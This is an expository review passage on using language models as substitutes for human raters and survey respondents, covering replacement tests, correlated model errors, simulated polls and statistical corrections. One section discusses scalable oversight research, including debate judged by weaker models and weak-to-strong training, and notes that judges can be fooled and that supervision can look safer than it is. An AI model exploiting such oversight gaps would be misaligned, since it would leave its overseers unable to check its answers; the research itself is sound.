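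Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary assistants on the divisive items, winning 18% of comparisons. They tended to assume that everyone would apply the instructions the same way. Step-by-step reasoning did help ordinary assistants.

None of the models predicted chatbot preferences well. Averaged over five model sizes, the best set-up's predictions had a correlation of just 0.18 with how much people disagreed about each item. On the most divisive items, even the most accurate model was off by an average of 18 percentage points. Ni and colleagues had chosen these items so that the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters, so always answering "50–50" would be off by at most 17 points.

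More recent studies find that models' responses do reflect which items are contested. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models disagreed with each other much more about texts that people also disagreed about. In the more reliable of the studies it re-examined, the models' agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), the less three human annotators agreed about a question, the less likely models were to commit to an answer.

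It is easier for a model to recognise that a question is difficult than to reproduce people's answers to it. If two people say yes and one says no, a model that answers "hard to say" has recognised the difficulty but matches none of them. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title.

### Tests for replacing human raters

Calderon and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether a model may replace human raters. The test leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the model or that rater better matches the rest. The model gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and passes if, with that allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the raters.

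On nine of ten data sets, at least one model passed the test with some prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compare conversations with chatbots, the task closest to preference training. That data set had only 120 items, but collecting more would probably not have changed the result.

This test needs the same people to rate many of the same items, which is rare in preference data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's and recalculates how well the three agree across all items. It repeats this with resampled items and passes the model if agreement reliably stays above

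$$R_{\text{people}} - 0.1\,(1-R_{\text{people}})$$

where $R_{\text{people}}$ is the agreement among people, corrected for chance. For one collection of text preferences, this was 0.28. The permitted loss was then a tenth of 0.72, so agreement had to stay above about 0.21.

Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Whether a model passed depended mostly on the task. For example, all 11 models passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on ratings of loneliness.

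The test works well for judges that are meant to give correct answers. On a set of photographs with known labels, eight of the nine set-ups that matched or exceeded human accuracy passed, and all 36 less accurate ones failed.

The test is less informative about preferences. Agreement among people was only 0.12 for two collections of image preferences, 0.04 for video and 0.01 for synthetic speech. Because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement, a model that answers at random can pass once agreement falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when people's agreement is at least 0.2.

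A model can also pass without answering as people do. In 49 of the 71 passing cases, adding the model raised the group's agreement above that of three people. Higher agreement helps produce a clean label, but it removes variety that matters when the aim is to represent people. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version of the test that fails a model for raising agreement too much, and another that tests each group of raters separately. When they tested groups separately on ratings of chatbot safety, three of the four models that had passed overall failed among Latinx raters.

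Claims that models outperform people at judging contested items need particular care. If researchers select only items on which two raters gave different answers to a yes/no question, the raters' agreement with each other is 0%. Any third set of answers, even a random one, will match exactly one of the two raters on each item. Its average agreement with them is therefore 50%, which makes it seem better than both.

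In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) checked for this effect in ratings of code and the messages that describe it. They held one person out of the selection to act as the judge. On contested code summaries, this human judge showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. Under a fair comparison, the best judge from each of three earlier studies scored below a human rater overall, and three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

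### Many raters with the same mistakes

Averaging many ratings cancels errors only if the raters make different ones. If every pair of raters has errors with a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ raters are worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.5, 13 raters are worth 1.9 and a thousand are worth 2.0. AlpacaFarm's 13 raters disagreed mainly according to which of the three underlying models they used, so ten more prompts for the same models would have added little.

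Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, compared groups of people with groups of models. Each person or model judged whether news headlines were real. Half of the headlines had been altered, for example by swapping women and men. The table shows the accuracy of one rater and of eight raters' averaged judgements. The last column gives the calculated accuracy of a majority vote of eight if all errors were independent and all headlines equally hard.

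| | One rater | Eight raters | Eight independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | 0.611 | 0.61 |
| Models | 0.61 | 0.652 | 0.73 |

People gained about as much as independent raters would, while models gained about a third as much. The close match for people is partly coincidental, because their errors overlapped somewhat and the study averaged degrees of belief instead of counting votes.

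Abels and Lenaerts measured the overlap with a statistic called *Q*:

$$Q = \frac{ad-bc}{ad+bc}$$

Here $a$ is the number of headlines both raters judge correctly, $d$ is the number both get wrong, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only the first or only the second rater gets right. Suppose two raters each judge 60 of 100 headlines correctly. If both are right on 36, both are wrong on 16, and each alone is right on 24, *Q* is 0. If both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and each alone is right on 10, *Q* is 0.875. *Q* averaged 0.387 for pairs of people and 0.855 for pairs of models.

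Averaging can also make a shared bias easier to see. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of models showed a statistically significant bias, but the average across all the models did, because averaging removed some of the noise and left the bias.

Groups that mixed people with the strongest models scored 0.678, compared with 0.654 for strong models alone, even though the people were less accurate individually. When software learned which members to trust on each kind of headline, the mixed groups scored 0.813 and the strong models alone scored 0.752. That method needs headlines with known answers, and preference data has no known answers.

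In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested larger votes. They collected 25 answers per question from each of five open-weight models, for a total of 125 votes, on common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. None of five ways of combining the votes was consistently more accurate than a single answer. Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence did not help, because confidence was a better guide to other models' answers than to the correct answer.

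Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Different models' answers were correlated, by up to 0.35, even when the models had to choose A, B, C or D in response to random strings of characters. Common facts in the training data cannot explain this correlation, so the researchers suggest that similar designs and training also play a part.

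Preference data has no correct answers that would expose a mistake all the raters share. If every simulated rater slightly overrates long replies, adding more raters will only strengthen the reward model's bias toward length. People may have the same bias. In AlpacaFarm, crowd workers chose the longer reply 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%.

### Weak models as stand-ins for human judges

Some researchers use simulated judges to study how people could supervise future AI systems that know more than they do. In one proposal, called *debate*, two strong models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Researchers often have a model play the judge, and limit it by withholding a text that the debaters can read or by choosing a weaker model.

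These limits imitate different human shortcomings. Withholding the text leaves the judge without facts, and the game-character experiments described earlier suggest that this is more reliable than telling a model to ignore something in its prompt. Using a weaker model limits the judge's ability, but there is less reason to expect its mistakes to resemble a person's. Models imitating Norwegian pupils had difficulty with different questions than the pupils did, and the smallest model in the general-knowledge experiment gave ten as the number of bones in an adult.

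In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human and model judges answered questions about stories they could not read. Without help, models were right 48% of the time and people 60%. After a debate, the figures were 76% and 88%. The model judges' results therefore predicted the 28-point gain for people but underestimated their accuracy by 12 points. People and models may still have been fooled by different false arguments.

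Studies with human judges have not always found that debate helps. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people one written argument for each answer, and their accuracy did not improve. Michael and colleagues allowed longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Because the format of the debate matters, a model judge that matches people in one format still needs to be checked in another.

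In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge lacked a text that the debaters had, it did better after a debate than when it answered alone. Results were mixed on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge lacked ability rather than information. A weak model is also a more doubtful substitute for a person on these tasks, so the mixed results may not carry over to human judges.

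In a related experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 often ended up close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its teacher. The researchers point out that a strong model could learn to repeat human mistakes more easily than GPT-2's, because it has read an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting the mistakes people make. An experiment with a weak model as teacher would then make human supervision look safer than it is, even if the weak model made as many mistakes as a person.

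## Whether simulated answers can replace human ones

A simulation can replace a survey only if the model has learned how people of a given kind answer, its errors are small compared with those of a survey the researcher could afford, and its accuracy on tested questions carries over to new ones.

Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that simulations could become good enough for researchers to use the data as if it came from human participants. For now, according to Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Anthis recommends them for pilot studies, for planning sample sizes and for use alongside human samples, and thinks another year of work could improve them substantially.

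### What models have learned about people

The best evidence that models have learned something general about people comes from experiments. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as simulated Americans in each condition and calculated the effects in the same way.

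The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating results it had read.

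But predicting an effect is easier than predicting an answer, because subtraction removes any error that the two conditions share. If a message raises support for a policy from 40% to 45%, a model that predicts a rise from 60% to 65% gets the effect right but both levels wrong by 20 points. GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley in The Conversation.

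Simulations of psychology experiments were less successful. In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, GPT-4 took the place of the participants in 154 published studies. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Where the original study had found no effect, GPT-4 produced a significant one 71.6% of the time. A significant simulated effect is therefore almost no evidence of a real one. If half of a researcher's hypotheses are true, a significant simulated effect raises the probability that a particular hypothesis is true only from 50% to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.716), or 51%. This calculation assumes that the published null results are correct, although some of those studies may have missed real effects.

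Experiments also provide little information about people of a given kind, since most of the effects are averages over everyone. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, from the polling company Verasight, reports a more informative survey of 2,000 Americans from December 2025. One question was how often people had found it easy to get the health care they needed.

| Answer | Real, under $50,000 | Simulated, under $50,000 | Real, over $150,000 | Simulated, over $150,000 |
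|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Usually | 33% | 0% | 34% | 96% |
| Sometimes | 17% | 100% | 10% | 4% |
| Never | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The model had correctly learned that richer Americans get care more easily, but it exaggerated this modest difference into a nearly complete separation. It also got the most common answer wrong in both groups.

### How many people a simulation is worth

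The average of a random sample of *n* people typically misses the population's average by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. The digital twins' averages missed by 0.35σ. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.35\,\sigma \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{1}{0.35^2} \approx 8$$

Peng and colleagues round this to ten people. Even eight is slightly too high, because 0.35 is the average size of the twins' errors, while the survey formula gives a root-mean-square error. The twins' root-mean-square error would be larger than 0.35. Comparing the average size of the errors for both the twins and the survey gives about five people. On an evenly divided yes/no question, where σ is 50 percentage points, an error of 0.35σ is 17.5 points.

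Adding simulated respondents doesn't reduce the model's error, because they all share it. If that error is *b* and the simulated answers have a standard deviation of *s*, the expected squared error with *m* simulated respondents is $b^2 + s^2/m$, and only the second term shrinks as *m* grows. The table uses *b* = 0.35σ and *s* = 0.7σ.

| Simulated respondents | Apparent margin of error (95%) | Typical real error | Equivalent number of people |
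|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.43σ | 0.41σ | 6 |
| 100 | ±0.14σ | 0.36σ | 8 |
| 10,000 | ±0.01σ | 0.35σ | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.001σ | 0.35σ | 8 |

If a client buys ten thousand simulated respondents instead of a hundred, the margin of error shrinks to a tenth of its width, but the estimate is just as biased.

In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) look for the number of simulated answers that still gives a trustworthy confidence interval, and treat it as the size of the human sample the model can stand in for.

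Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use squared error instead. They average the error over many questions and ask how many random people would do equally well. For example, if people split 60–40 and the model predicts 50–50, the squared error over the two options is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. One random person's answer has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. On that question, the model is worth 0.48/0.02, or 24 people.

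The study asked 13 of its 16 models to estimate the percentages directly. The other three, the smallest open models, struggled to do this, so the researchers had them answer as an individual person and calculated the percentages from the probability of each answer. On 961 questions from seven large survey programmes, open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters were worth 6 to 8 respondents, GPT-6 Astra was worth 21, and Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23. Among simple substitutes, an even split across the options was worth 4, and another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10, more than any of the open models.

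Combining the 16 models barely helped. Together they were worth only 25 respondents, but they would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. Agreement between models also does not show that they are right, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

Simulated answers have larger errors than an ordinary poll of a thousand people, but those errors can be small compared with the poll's error for a minor group. A group that makes up 2% of the public supplies only about 20 of the thousand respondents, and the best model is roughly as accurate as a sample of that size. Researchers often have only small samples of people who write little online, but the models are also worse at simulating these people. On the survey programmes covering Africa and Latin America, even the best model was no more accurate than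 a sample of 17 respondents.

### Accuracy on new questions

Bang and colleagues also tested the models on 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after all of the models had finished training. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents, and their ranking was almost the same as on the older questions. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better, so the higher figures don't show that new questions are easier. On two later poll reports, which the researchers didn't open until they had settled on their method, the models were worth 12 to 33 respondents.

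In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on people's answers in past experiments. This improved the match with human answers by 26% in studies the models had not seen.

A model's average accuracy carries over to new questions, but a client usually wants the answer to one question. The best model's answers were worth those of 23 respondents on average. It did better than that on three questions in four, but its worst tenth of questions produced half of its squared error. Familiar questions can also make a model look much better than it is. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, whose results have been public for years, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes.

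A poll by Verasight shows how a successful check of simulated answers can mislead. For *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) surveyed 1,500 Americans and had several OpenAI models answer as each of them. On approval of Donald Trump, the best model's percentages were off by an average of 4 points, and the worst model's by 23. Morris then asked the best model about a housing debate that had begun after its training data ended.

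| Answer | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules so that more homes get built | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation reversed the result, even when the people who didn't know are left out, because only 39% of those with an opinion wanted to limit the rules. Party labels probably explain why the simulation did well on the first question, since party predicts a person's view of Trump far better than it predicts their view of zoning.

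Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, raise a more general objection. They found that models that predict behaviour from written descriptions of experiments often pick up accidental patterns in the data. Under new conditions, the predictions could be very wrong or even reverse the true relationship, and standard validation did not reveal this. Validation typically holds back a random part of the data, which contains the same accidental patterns. A more demanding check holds back a whole topic, country or type of experiment.

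### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

Researchers do not have to choose between trusting a simulation and discarding it. They can interview a modest number of people, simulate those same people, and use the difference to correct a much larger simulation. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the estimator for an average:

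$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Z}_N + \left(\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Z}_n\right)$$

Here $\bar{Z}_N$ is the average simulated answer for *N* people known only by their characteristics, $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average real answer of the *n* people interviewed, and $\bar{Z}_n$ is the average simulated answer for those same *n* people.

As an example, 60% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Of 500 real people interviewed, 48% support it, but the simulation predicted 58% for those 500. The simulation was 10 points too high for them, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 10, or 50%. This is 2 points above the plain survey result because the 500 happened to include slightly too few of the kinds of people the model predicts will support the policy.

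The model's bias cancels out, however large it is, leaving only noise. With a very large *N*, the variance of the estimate is the variance of $Y - Z$, the gap between a person's real and simulated answers, divided by *n*. The method therefore helps if this gap varies less from person to person than the real answers do.

Weak simulations can fail that test. In the earlier example of under-dispersion, real answers had a standard deviation of 2, simulated answers had a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance was 0.4, for a correlation of 0.20. The variance of the difference between them is 4 + 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 4.2, which is higher than the human answers' own variance of 4. Multiplying every simulated answer by the covariance divided by the simulated variance, here 0.4, fixes this by reducing the variance of the difference to 4 + 0.16 − 0.32, or 3.84.

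With the best constant and unlimited simulated answers, the variance always falls by the square of the correlation *r*, and the human sample is worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Gain | 1,000 interviews are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,010 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 1,961 |
| 0.87 | about 300% | about 4,000 |

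Digital twins reached a correlation of about 0.20 on new questions, so they would save about one interview in 25. When people's own retest reliability is 0.75, a simulator can be expected to reach a correlation of at most 0.87. Even a perfect simulator would therefore only quadruple the effective sample size on such a question.

In practice, the gains have been small. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two American surveys, one on opinions and one on health, using census data on the characteristics of more than three million people. The best language models increased the effective sample size by 2.8% for opinions and 2.6% for health. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys increased it by 7.5% and 12.2%. Language models have an advantage on new questions, where conventional models have no earlier answers to learn from. On self-rated health,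 GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a conventional model trained on data from 1,000 people.

The method rests on several assumptions:

- The people interviewed represent the population, or the survey's weights make them do so. If people who distrust institutions refuse to take part, the correction will not reveal it.
- The simulated people come from the same population, and the facts about them mean the same thing in both files.
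- The same model, prompt and settings produce both sets of simulated answers. A provider that updates its model halfway through would break this.
- The model has not learned from the human answers that correct it. Otherwise it will look too accurate for the people interviewed, and the correction will be too small.
- The human sample is large enough to estimate the correction, including within any group that the researcher reports separately.

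The formula also applies only to averages. Gains were usually smaller when Wei and Zhu estimated how answers varied with age, sex, education or race. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several estimators of this type improve precision in experiments. They also provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and predictions.

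Bang and colleagues combine the two sources more simply, by counting the simulation as extra respondents. If 52% of 100 people express support and a model as informative as 23 people predicts 60%, the pooled estimate is (100 × 52 + 23 × 60) / 123, or 53.5%. On average over many questions, the pooled estimate is as accurate as a survey of 123 people.

Pooling in effect adds a fixed number of respondents, while the correction method multiplies the existing number. For a model whose answers are worth 23 respondents and have a correlation of 0.2, pooling adds more in samples below about 550, and correction adds more in larger ones. But pooling leaves part of the model's bias in the estimate, so correction is safer for a single important question.

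### Checks that need little human data

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, an AAAI conference paper, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks that researchers can run before paying for a large survey. They tried the checks on a content moderation task in which simulated men, women and average people used a six-point scale to rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups.

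The first check is whether the simulated average person's rating falls between those of simulated men and women. If men give a claim an average of 2 and women give it 4, the average person can't give it 5. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met this condition on at least 80% of claims. A stricter version requires the same mixture of men and women to explain the average person's ratings on every claim in a topic, and 19 combinations passed it. Failing the simple version is not always serious. When a model gives men and women nearly the same rating, a trivial change in the average person's rating can put it outside their range.

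The other check compares the gap between groups with what any informed person would expect. Men and women should agree about how harmful it is to say that a circle is round, and they should differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 produced a gap between men and women of 3.42 points on abortion, but also one of 0.45 points on obvious facts. GPT-4 produced no gap on the facts and almost none on abortion.

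Training GPT-3.5 on human ratings of just 40 claims made the gaps between its simulated men and women match expectations on every topic tested, but it made the arithmetic worse. The newest model in the study was GPT-5-mini, and current models may do better.

A model that exaggerates every stereotype could pass both checks, so passing them is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. They are still an easy way to reject a bad simulation, as are the repeated prompts, reordered options and invented items described earlier. Another easy test is to include a few questions with known human answers and see whether the model predicts them more accurately than an even split or last year's result.

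Researchers should also check the prompt's wording. Morris told the models to give the answer that was "most likely" for each persona. Even a perfectly informed model would then produce far too little variety. In the December 2025 survey, 43% of people called a university degree "somewhat important" in the job market, and this was the most common answer in every group that Verasight reported. Giving each persona its group's most likely answer would raise that figure to 100%, as the simulation did. The wording cannot explain every error, however, because on access to health care the simulation never chose the most common answer.

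### What different uses require

**Trying out a questionnaire.** Simulated answers do not need to be accurate to reveal bugs in survey software, and Morris accepts this use. Finding confusing questions is harder, because the simulated people must misunderstand what real people misunderstand. Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025), in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, a presentation from the research organisation NORC, compared five models' answers with those of about 1,000 Americans who had said in their own words what AI meant to them. The models' answers differed from people's in length and range of vocabulary. Models typically wrote a tidy paragraph about machines that perform tasks requiring human intelligence. After training on only 100 human answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote things like "hype" and "Soulless software created by the devil himself". These answers were much closer to how people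 write, but the study did not test whether the trained model could identify confusing questions.

A simulation that ranks five messages correctly is useful even if its estimate for each one is wrong. Experimental evidence supports this use best, particularly for narrowing a long list before testing it on people. The evidence is weaker for choosing among similar options. In 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations between predicted and actual effects, though these were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

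Using the predicted effect sizes to plan an experiment is riskier, because the number of participants needed rises with the inverse square of the effect size. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 people per group under the usual standards. If the simulation predicts that effect but the true one is half as large, the experiment needs about 400 people per group, and one with only 100 will probably miss the effect.

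Estimating a population figure requires getting its level right, so simulated answers need to be combined with real ones. Bang and colleagues found that real answers help most inside the prompt. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 on its own was as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. That rose to 39 when it was given the real results of three other questions from the same survey, and to 51 when it was given half the survey. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people everything and pooling their answers with the model's was equivalent to 81 respondents, while asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the rest was equivalent to 72. When the same question had been asked a few weeks earlier, the old result was better than any of these, equivalent to 286 respondents, and pooling it with a simulation added at most 1%.

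**Predicting an individual** requires a high correlation between simulated and real answers across people, and 0.20 is very low. It reduces the typical error by only 2% compared with predicting the average for everyone. If answers follow a bell curve, a twin with that correlation would correctly pick which of two random customers was keener 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.7 would raise this to 75%.

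A model can help break down a poll result from real people by group. Suppose a poll finds 60% support, and the model on its own predicts 50% for everyone and 40% for pensioners. The researcher can subtract the predicted 10-point gap from the poll result and estimate 50% for pensioners. In tests by Bang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for a group were as accurate as a survey of 27 of its members when the model worked alone, 116 with this adjustment, and 163 when the prompt included the overall result.

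Those figures measure accuracy, but speaking for people also involves their right to be heard. A council that correctly predicted its residents' answers would still not have consulted them. Pensioners at a public meeting can object to the question, raise a problem nobody had thought to ask about, or withdraw their support when the plan changes. Bickley notes that a simulated respondent has no lived experience, local knowledge or stake in the outcome.
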